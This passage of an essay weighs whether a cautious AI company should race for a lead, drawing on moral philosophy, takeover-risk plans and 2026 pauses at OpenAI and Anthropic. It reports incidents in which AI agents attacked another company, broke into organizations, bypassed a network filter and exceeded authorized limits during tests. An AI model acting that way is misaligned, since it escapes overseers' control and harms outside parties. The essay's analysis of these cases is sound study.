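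Suppose the professor asks a friend who knows her habits what to do. It seems clear that the friend should tell her to decline. Actualists take this as evidence for their view. Possibilists can accept that this is good advice but deny that it describes the professor's duty. They can say that the friend, too, has to do the best she can for the student, which is to stop the professor from agreeing. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gave the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

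Writers on AI strategy are in the friend's position, so they don't have to settle the philosophical dispute before making a recommendation. A possibilist may believe that a company has a duty to take the lead and then use up that lead on safety work. She can still refuse to recommend taking the lead if she expects the company to keep racing. The remaining dispute is whether that company does wrong by staying out.

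The philosopher Travis Timmerman describes a hybrid view that separates a person's moral duty from what she should decide in practice. It includes a practical "ought" that takes people's shortcomings into account and can require someone to do a wrong act now to keep herself from doing a worse one later. On this view, a company that stays out of the AI race because it doesn't trust itself would be failing in its moral duty but still making the right practical decision.

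A company also differs from the professor because the chief executive who speeds it up may no longer be in charge when it should slow down. Even possibilism gives her little support if she knew this could happen. Michael Zimmerman, one of its main defenders, says that what matters is what a person can control. A chief executive who won't control the later decision can't justify racing by saying that her company will be able to stop.

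### Clymer's plan

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* has much the same structure as the professor's choice. The only aim of Clymer's Magma is to minimize the risk that AI systems, or people using them, take over the world, and it pursues this aim even when that requires dangerous actions. Clymer called his advice a dangerous plan for a dangerous world, and he assumed that AI able to outperform top human experts was less than three years away.

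In the first half of the plan, which lasts until AI makes AI research more than three times as fast, Magma should improve its models at roughly the maximum speed. It can put some resources into safety, but not enough to slow itself down by more than about 5%. Clymer admitted that this sounds reckless, but argued that AI systems are not very dangerous at this stage, so going faster does little harm. He expected slowing down to become more useful as the systems grew more capable. He chose the threefold figure to make the advice concrete and called it fairly arbitrary.

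After that point, Magma moves towards one of three outcomes. It can automate its own research safely, by building AI researchers at least as trustworthy and capable as the people they replace. It can join other developers in a long coordinated pause, which Clymer preferred if it was achievable. Or it can slow down alone, let others overtake it and use its remaining resources and influence to make AI safer. Clymer found it hard to give rules for choosing among these. The choice depends on whether other developers will cooperate, whether withdrawing would make Magma's warnings more credible, and above all whether Magma is still among the leaders.

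Most of Clymer's detailed advice concerns the first half. He discusses the choice that follows in an appendix, where he holds some of his rules of thumb only weakly. This is reasonable, because the right choice depends on facts that nobody has yet. But it makes the plan more definite where it agrees with a company's commercial interests than where it conflicts with them, so the plan is less useful for a company that needs persuading to act against those interests.

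Clymer also explained why the later months matter so much. If AI assistance makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma gets more than six years' worth of progress. This is a strong argument for being ahead when such systems arrive, if the company uses them for safety. A company that uses them to build stronger models instead gets several years of capability progress and understands even less about what it has built.

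In the first half of his plan, Clymer wanted Magma to race, but also to spend most of its early safety budget on preparation, especially on warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research and building security strong enough to resist governments. A company that did all this and then refused to slow down would still leave something useful behind, unlike one that took only the advice about speed.

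Nothing in the plan holds a company to the second half. Clymer distinguished the plan from the safety frameworks that companies publish, and said that he did not mean it to be enforceable or to let a company justify its actions openly. Unlike the ideal Magma, a company that resembles Professor Procrastinate needs enforcement, because a private plan to race now and think again later does nothing to help it resist temptation.

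One reader's reaction shows how the plan can encourage racing even in someone who is worried about it. He guessed that if the leading developer shut down and called on the others to stop, there was perhaps a 15% chance the important ones would listen. He thought they would ignore a developer that was behind. He wondered whether he should help the developer most likely to stop get further ahead, and said he found the question painful. His reasoning holds only if that developer would actually stop.

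### When racing ahead pays

Some invented figures show how much depends on the second step. Suppose that the risk of an AI takeover is 20% if the company takes the lead and then spends it on safety. The risk is 45% if the company takes the lead and doesn't spend it, and 35% if the company never speeds up at all. Let *p* be the chance that the company will spend its lead once it has one. The risk from speeding up is then:

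20% × *p* + 45% × (1 − *p*) = 45% − 25% × *p*

Speeding up brings the risk below 35% only if *p* is more than 40%. If *p* is 30%, the risk rises to 37.5%, and the company should have stayed where it was. If *p* is 70%, the risk falls to 27.5%, and the plan is worth following.

Racing may also shorten the lead, because rivals copy what works, raise money and hurry to catch up. A shorter lead leaves less time for safety work, so even a company that uses its whole lead for that work achieves less. If this raises the 20% to 30%, speeding up is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 67%. The next table shows how the threshold changes when other figures change.

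| Situation (all figures invented) | Risk if the company leads and spends its lead | Risk if it leads and doesn't | Risk if it never speeds up | Speeding up pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Racing shortens the lead | 30% | 45% | 35% | 67% |
| Early preparation helps even if the company never slows down | 20% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Staying back calms rivals or makes warnings more credible | 20% | 45% | 30% | 60% |
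| Spending the lead achieves little | 36% | 45% | 35% | No value is high enough |

The row about preparation supports Clymer by showing that the first half of his plan is easier to defend if companies carry out the whole plan. The last row matters most to critics who doubt that a few months of safety work would help much. If taking the lead and using it for safety work is no safer than never speeding up, the company's good character makes no difference to the choice.

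In the usual story, Professor Procrastinate will certainly fail, whereas nobody knows what a company will do. *Probabilism*, a paper in the same philosophical debate, develops a third answer that fits the view that people are free only if the future is open. If the future is open, there may not yet be any fact about whether the company will spend its lead. The most anyone can then take into account is the chance that it will, which is what the calculation uses. Like the length of the lead, this chance is a descriptive premise, and the pauses that real companies have or haven't made are evidence about it.

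Founders will probably overestimate this chance. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* gives several reasons why a company might fail to stop at the right time. The signs of danger are subtle, and people find it especially hard to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan. Employees who don't believe in the risk will probably look for ways around the safety procedures. Getting an organization to pause indefinitely is hard even after it has noticed that it should.

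These difficulties compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has an 80% chance of noticing when it should slow down. If it notices, it has a 70% chance of slowing down, and if it slows down, it has a 70% chance of keeping to this until the safety work is finished. The chance that it does all three is about 39%, just below the threshold for the starting figures, even though a founder could feel fairly confident about each step.

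A company may also use only part of its lead for safety work. If that work reduced the risk steadily, using half the lead would lower the risk from 45% to 32.5%, which is still better than if the company had never sped up. But some safety work is of little use until it is complete. If using half the lead lowers the risk only to 42%, the company has made the world more dangerous than if it had never sped up, even though it can truthfully claim to have spent months on safety.

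The best response to a low *p* may be to raise it before speeding up. A company could give an outside body the power to halt its training runs, or sign agreements with its investors that take effect when AI reaches a stated level. If this raised *p* from 30% to 70%, speeding up would carry a 27.5% risk, compared with 35% for staying back. An actualist would approve, because the commitment would change what the company will actually do later. The best time to make such a commitment is before the company has a lead, when it has less to lose by promising to give the lead up. Outsiders could also learn something about *p* from a company's refusal to commit.

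### How safe the ideal developer would be

The 20% risk for a company that does everything right is optimistic compared with two forecasts from 2022. The forecaster Eli Lifland and the researcher Charlotte Siegmann examined Karnofsky's scenario and separately estimated the chance that Magma, a careful company with at least six months to spare, would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland gave it a 25% chance of success and Siegmann gave it 56%, which means a 75% or 44% risk of failure.

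Lifland thought that Magma would eventually need an AI that shares human values so fully that people could safely hand it control of the future. He added up the most likely ways to get one, giving 10% to unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% each to three more definite approaches: a fundamental theory of how agents work, a makeshift method that turns out to be good enough, and finding an AI's goals inside the model and redirecting them.

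Siegmann assumed for simplicity that an AI only has to do what its developers intend. She put the chance of this happening without special effort at 10–60%. If it didn't, she thought there was a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants to help. She gave Magma a 50–90% chance of success with such assistants and 10% without them. Using the middle of each range gives an overall chance of success of about 61%, slightly above the 56% from her full calculation.

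Both forecasts were rough. Lifland expected that after a few months of full-time thought, his estimate would fall between 10% and 50%, while Siegmann expected a range of 42% to 78%. Lifland also warned that he might be significantly more pessimistic about a company with less time or less caution than Magma.

If the forecasts are roughly right, they change the break-even calculation a good deal. On Siegmann's figure, leading and then behaving perfectly carries a 44% risk, so speeding up can reduce the total risk only if staying back would be riskier. On Lifland's figure, staying back would have to carry a risk above 75%. Someone could believe this, perhaps because every other developer is reckless, but then the case for taking the lead depends much more on how bad the rivals are than on how good Magma is.

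Lifland and Siegmann also suggested a change to Magma's plan that would be especially hard for an imperfect company. Careful developers would agree in advance to deploy whichever system is best aligned, regardless of who built it. In their example, one company has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and a second has a 4% chance. The first company then tests its system. Most results may be discouraging even though the average is 10%. For instance, a test might lower the company's estimate to 2% four times out of five and raise it to 42% the fifth time. After a discouraging result, the first company should let the second one try.

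The ideal Magma would do so. Lifland and Siegmann expected real decision-makers to find it hard, because most people are susceptible to prestige and deploying such a system would bring great prestige. They suggested making it more prestigious to hold back a dangerous model. This is useful second-best advice because it starts from a weakness people actually have and looks for a way to reduce its harm.

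### Plans for developers with less will or less time

Defenders of the cautious leader have themselves adapted the exercise to worse conditions. Greenblatt set out five plans for different levels of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to sacrifice to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The lead times and tasks in the table come from an AI-generated abstract of his post.

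| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI develops slowly under control |
| B | The American government | 1–3 years | Use the time the government has secured for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | Make AI safe enough, quickly and perhaps crudely, to hand work over to it |
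| D | A small team inside a company | Little, with limited computing power | Get useful research out of AI and prepare for a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Increase political will |

The same abstract puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are second-hand, and they don't show how much of the difference comes from good conduct, because a world with enough political will for Plan A probably also has better institutions and more time.

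The deal between the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* belongs near the top of this scale, since it delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Further down, Plan C is for a company, Plan D is for a few of its employees, and under Plan E the main job is to persuade others to care. Because the advice is for different people in each case, Greenblatt avoids telling a reluctant company to carry out part of a plan that needs a willing one. According to the abstract, he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

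A set of plans like this can excuse companies too easily, just as actualism can excuse the professor. The executives of a company that could follow Plan C may decide that the company lacks the will to do so, leave the problem to a small safety team and regard themselves as realistic, even though the missing will is their own. Unlike the chief executive, a safety researcher with no power over the company's strategy has good reason to treat its reluctance as fixed and follow Plan D.

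In 2026 Greenblatt and a colleague supplied the ideas for a much more detailed roadmap for Plan C. It assumes that a responsible company is in front and that its leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But these leaders are biased towards going ahead and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Their lead is 1 to 12 months, compared with the 6 to 24 months that Karnofsky gave Magma.

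This developer is much closer to the companies that critics have in mind. It means well but has the faults one would expect in people who have worked for years to win a race. Because the developer is more realistic, the plan offers much less assurance of safety. Its authors called it a very rough draft and said that it does not ensure a high degree of safety. They thought that the most likely result of following it was arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. The company would sometimes have to proceed at substantial risk because the dangers from outside were even greater, and it would not know very precisely how large its own risk was.

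They also expected real companies to act much less reasonably than the plan describes, and they called it a recommendation for using limited resources, not a prediction. That defence works better here than it did for Karnofsky's Magma, because they built some of the leaders' likely failings into the advice. It is still incomplete, because if companies will act much less reasonably, somebody still has to work out which parts of the roadmap would help a company that follows only those parts.

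The roadmap also considers a company that stops improving its models and lets rivals overtake it, which the roadmap calls self-immolation and Clymer calls self-destruction. The company could move all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever takes the lead. Making such a large sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that it was serious. One of Clymer's readers similarly suggested that such a company should spend everything it had left on research or on lobbying for regulation instead of closing altogether.

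The main argument against this is that competitors might not use the safety methods the company gave them. The roadmap takes this argument seriously but warns that it could be self-serving, since a company that preferred to stay in front would want to believe it. It says companies are very unlikely to choose this option, because chief executives would push hard to keep their position, but that people could quite plausibly later see it as obviously the right choice. It compares the choice to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though someone with fewer scruples would have taken the refuser's place.

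This is close to the hybrid view in the debate about Professor Procrastinate. The authors recognized that giving up the lead might be the morally right course, and they wrote most of their advice for leaders who would not take it. That seems reasonable for advisers, but it doesn't excuse those leaders. A company that is unwilling to spend a few months of its lead is very unlikely to surrender all of it. Staying out of the race is more realistic for founders who have not yet entered it, since they would have much less to give up.

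## Checking the factual assumptions against developers' record

Whether a developer should take the lead depends on how long the lead would last and whether the developer would use it for safety. Both are questions of fact, and a good deal of evidence about them emerged in 2026. By then, enough models had come out for outsiders to measure how closely developers follow one another. Two of the leading American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), also stopped or postponed some of their own work for safety reasons.

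### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines models' test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports that, by Epoch's count, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest stay after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

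Karnofsky assumed that Magma could wait 6 to 24 months. Suppose a company has a model that would lead for seven weeks if released today. If the company waits six months and its rivals keep to their schedules, a rival's better model will have been in use for more than four months by the time the company releases its own. The company will have had time to make its system safer, but it won't have kept a less careful developer's system out of use.

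The seven-week figure is for individual models, so companies may stay in front for longer. A company keeps first place when it replaces its own best model with a better one.

Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It also found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. An American company that could count on all its American rivals to wait would therefore have a lead over China just inside Karnofsky's range, although open models might well catch up sooner. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,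 wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

These comparisons cover only released models, but a developer's lead also depends on unreleased ones. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back the model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quoted him in *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). If he was right, Anthropic had a longer lead early in the year than a list of released models would suggest. But its rivals may have had unreleased models too, so he could only estimate the lead. Karnofsky, who has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, made a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of changes to the company's safety policy.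 He wrote that it is hard to know what competitors' models can do, especially those they use only internally or are still training.

The length of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. After Anthropic let the nonprofit METR review its internal data and interview its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If all developers speed up this much, a gap in ability that would have taken rivals four months to close will take two. If only the leader speeds up, its lead may grow. Past gaps between releases don't show which will happen.

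A company with close rivals could still delay for a long time if those rivals were equally cautious. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2022, and a seven-week gap is no evidence against it, because equally cautious developers could all wait a year and still be seven weeks apart. The relevant evidence is how rivals respond when one developer slows down. In 2026 Karnofsky thought that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all hold back but each does better by going ahead. Presumably he meant that some developers would rather race even if the others agreed to stop. He didn't name them, and he allowed that their attitude could change.

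On this evidence, a single company probably has a lead of a few months at most. Greenblatt's Plan C, which assumes a lead of 2 to 9 months, is more realistic in this respect than Karnofsky's scenario. A shorter lead also makes racing to get one harder to justify.

### Whether a cautious company can stay in front

Some critics think that no company can be both cautious and in the lead for long. Training a frontier model costs so much that only the largest technology firms and a few big investors can pay for it, and they have to justify the expense. They won't spend billions on a model that its developer may withhold for the good of humanity. If they suspect a developer would do this, they can take their money and computing power to a less scrupulous one, and many of the researchers will follow. A developer that begins with good intentions must therefore behave like a profit-maximizer or lose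 the lead to one.

The critics' main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's main backer, had no board seat, but within days it came close to taking most of the staff and computing power, and Altman returned. The critics conclude that a corporate structure designed to protect the public lasts only until it threatens profits. They accept that safety and profit often coincide, since customers want reliable products, but expect the two to conflict when being first is worth so much that larger risks become profitable.

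This is a more serious objection than the complaint that executives are greedy. In Estlund's terms, an executive who loses her funding by being cautious is unable to act like Magma, not just unwilling. She can still stop her own company's work, but she can't also stay ahead, as Magma must. Her investors, however, could choose to keep paying. The argument therefore shows at most that a company cannot stay ahead while its backers refuse to support it. The company and its backers together are still unwilling, rather than unable, to act like Magma.

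Anthropic provided a partial test of how much caution investors will tolerate in November 2026. The company made its stock-market debut on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

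The rise in the share price is weak evidence. As Tech Trenches pointed out, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares regardless of the essay. The delay was also already public, because Anthropic had disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently put off training a new model for more than a month. It listed this among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

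The prospectus is better evidence, because investors put in $81 billion after Anthropic told them about the delay. The claim that investors will abandon a developer over any costly act of caution therefore looks false. But one of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft, which a company interested only in profit would also want. Nobody has yet asked shareholders to accept a year without a better model while a competitor sells one.

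Amodei has answered critics who say that Anthropic behaves like any other company. One of them, Nathan Calvin, listed its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research and its retreat from earlier safety commitments. Amodei replied with choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discussed the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepted that these choices had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

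Both lists can be accurate. If competition limits how cautious a company can be, we would expect its leaders to make some real sacrifices while spending about as heavily on speed as their rivals do. Karnofsky went further, writing that he did not believe a voluntary safety policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. He was explaining why Anthropic had withdrawn the best-known promise to do so.

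### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted largely of conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would not train or deploy it without matching safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to wait, which many people understood as a promise to pause even if other developers did not.

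Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company distinguishes the precautions it plans to take whatever others do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, and explains that it cannot commit to the stricter ones unilaterally. An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would affect its decisions:

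| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
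| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic didn't say how many months count as a significant lead.

The commitment in the first row is much like Karnofsky's advice to Magma, which is to use a lead for safety while it lasts. This isn't surprising, since he led the work on the new policy. But he had assumed that Magma had a lead, whereas Anthropic promised to act only if it found that it had one. If he was right that competitors' internal models are hard to assess, Anthropic may seldom have the clear evidence that the commitment requires, even when it is well ahead.

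The appendix also doesn't require a delay when rivals are close behind and their precautions are poor, which critics of the thought experiment consider the most likely situation. Anthropic then has to decide case by case. In the notes to version 3.1, which followed in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it to.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on with weak precautions, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic said that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, which announced the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the American political climate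 had become less favourable to regulation and that some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that nobody can yet stop the most capable state attackers and that doing so would probably take government help.

Karnofsky's account is more revealing about how the old policy worked in practice. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or did something with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he worried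 about the effect on its judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by an AI governance research group, also lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for the rewrite.

Karnofsky also thought that a pause wouldn't persuade anyone, because evidence of danger tends to be ambiguous for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that stopped at such a point to look deluded, and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and hire people. He allowed that a unilateral pause might become the right choice, and had written a private document about when, but he didn't trust anyone to specify the circumstances in advance.

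Karnofsky said that voluntary pauses had never been a core aim of such policies, and that the 2023 proposal he had worked on with METR let a developer continue if its rivals did, provided it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. One recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

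It is also unclear how much influence a developer would lose by pausing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that Amodei admits a company can set an example for the industry from second place. If so, falling behind for a few months needn't end the company's usefulness, and the case for never pausing alone is weaker than Anthropic made it sound.

Karnofsky's position in 2026 is consistent with his earlier advice. He told Magma to wait on the assumption that no rival would overtake it, and he opposed committing Anthropic to wait when he thought rivals would overtake it. But his advice to his own company doesn't rely on the long lead he assumed for Magma, so defenders of the thought experiment can hardly present that lead as a fair description of the industry.

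### The delays of 2026

Developers did delay some of their work for safety in 2026, in several different ways.

| Dates | Developer | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | A choice that Amodei counts among its costly safety decisions | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on another company in July | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
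| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape from network restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Shelved |
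| November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the models it was preparing to deploy. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until restarting it on 28 August.

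Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September Reuters, citing the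 Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible to stop. OpenAI halted valuable work at short notice, in the middle of a race, and apparently gave up a release date. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would behave like Magma. After its agents have attacked another business, a company that carries on faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so even one that cares only about profit has reason to stop. Stopping after such an incident doesn't show that a company would accept a long slowdown to prevent one.

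An incident also removes the uncertainty that makes the decision hard. In the thought experiment, Magma may have to wait because its tests can't rule out that a model is deceiving it, even though outsiders have seen nothing go wrong. Karnofsky expected companies to spend a long time in this position. A developer that stops after an attack has shown that it can react to obvious danger, but not that it would notice a subtle one or keep waiting for months while competitors released better products.

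The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted it. The company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and it postponed pretraining, the first stage, from November to January to allow time for this work. Mathur (2026) reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new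 advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

Amodei also introduced a rule that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. This resembles the advice to Magma to use new systems for safety first, although two weeks is very short, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

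The blog Tech Trenches objected that outsiders could not check the delay, because they knew neither the original start date nor when training would actually begin. It still believed that Anthropic had moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also pointed out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Postponing a training run that would have produced a product much later is easier than withholding a product that is ready to sell.

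Six weeks is about a quarter of the shortest delay that Karnofsky assumed, but it is a larger sacrifice relative to the lead that Anthropic probably has. If the company is three months ahead, six weeks uses up half its lead, whereas a company with a two-year lead could wait six months and give up only a quarter. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to use a lead than of the lead's length. The same is true of Mythos, which Anthropic held back for about four months by Amodei's account. The model was already finished, so the delay may have cost the company sales without slowing its research, but it is the longest delay of known length and the closest to Karnofsky's minimum.

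OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Karnofsky thought equally cautious rivals could protect a developer's lead in roughly this way. But each company was responding mainly to problems with its own models, and neither could count on the other to pause again at a convenient time.

None of these delays shows that a company would plan to wait 6 to 24 months and then do it. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted the industry to slow down. He said that Anthropic would extend its own delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If Anthropic extended the delay while a competitor overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence than any pause in 2026 that a real company can act like Magma.

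## Keeping the ideal developer apart from real companies

A company that delayed its own work for a year would give outsiders some reason to trust it, but the delay would not mean that the writers who invented Magma had recommended that company. Their defenders say they never meant to recommend any. Critics answer that readers take the exercise as an endorsement anyway, and that some of the writers have encouraged them to do so.

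### What follows about a real company

The defenders are right about the logic. "A good developer with a long lead would spend it on safety" is a conditional claim, so it isn't evidence that any particular developer is good. Similarly, a textbook on how a conscientious surgeon prepares for an operation isn't evidence that any particular surgeon is conscientious, and it would be just as accurate if none were.

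A reader also cannot safely infer a company's character from its conduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI company in five is good. If 90% of good companies publish safety research, and 60% of the others do so because it attracts staff and customers, a company that publishes such research has only a 27% chance of being good. A long voluntary delay is more informative. If half of the good companies and only 5% of the others would accept one, a company that does has a 71% chance of being good.

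Even the most trustworthy company available may not deserve help. In the earlier example of racing ahead, which used invented figures, speeding up lowered the total risk only if a company had more than a 40% chance of spending its lead on safety. If the most trustworthy company has a 30% chance and its rivals have 10%, helping it speed up still raises the total risk.

### How readers get from Magma to a company

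One commenter on Clymer's plan wrote that Magma sounded most like Anthropic, especially because it both scales up its models and publishes safety work. Outsiders can see a company do both, and both are compatible with ordinary commercial motives. Clymer's Magma differs in having a single aim, which a reader cannot observe.

The reader who wondered whether to help the developer most likely to stop also asked whether he should become a major player himself, which would put him in Magma's position. The defenders' reply that Clymer endorsed no one doesn't help him, because he wasn't claiming otherwise. If having a careful developer in the lead would make the world safer, it is reasonable to look for the most likely candidate, and he needed to know how to recognize one.

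### The playbook

Karnofsky addressed this practical question in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He recommended four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and "successful-but-careful AI projects". He called the last highly controversial and said his audience often assumed it did more harm than good.

He thought a company could help even if it was only moderately competitive, provided it was much more concerned about alignment than its peers. It could earn money to support safety work, try out security practices for others to copy, and give worried people the experience and standing to be influential elsewhere. If it gained a lead of several months, it could use the first roughly human-level systems for a huge amount of automated safety research, which would put it in much the same position as Magma.

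Karnofsky drew on his nearcasts for a picture of success, but he was now going beyond a thought experiment and advising people on what to work on. They could follow this part of his advice only by choosing an actual company. He didn't say which one, and he said he rarely gave his views on particular companies in public. The no-endorsement reply therefore holds only in a narrower form, since he endorsed a type of company and left readers to decide whether any real one belonged to it.

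He acknowledged that the decision is hard. An AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and until its systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, its leaders can always argue that they need to move fast and raise money now to do good later. He warned that anyone who helps a company stay in the race needs to judge its leaders well, and he saw no "failsafe way to do that". He still thought people could get it roughly right, because the conventional wisdom about which companies were relatively good actors was neither empty nor wildly wrong. He offered no evidence for this.

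Karnofsky also responded to the objection that a careful company would speed up AI development. He said its effect could be small if it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had. Anthropic has not met this condition, since its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index early in 2024. Karnofsky had not promised that Anthropic would meet it, but anyone who uses the playbook to justify helping Anthropic needs a different answer to the objection.

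One reader of the playbook thought that a careful company would also do political harm. It has to attract investors and talented staff, which is hard if it says too loudly that everyone should slow down. He expected such a company to work against a slowdown and add to the sense of a race. If he was right, the company's money and good practices would come with a harm that Karnofsky did not account for.

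Karnofsky considered the charge that helping any AI company makes a person part of the problem. He agreed that the world would be better if few people did so rather than many, but he thought this was unachievable. Most people developing AI, in his view, did not believe in the danger or did not care about it, so one worried person's refusal would not influence them. This answers people who reject such work on principle, but it doesn't show that helping a given company does more good than harm. That depends on how well the helper has judged the company's leaders.

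### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

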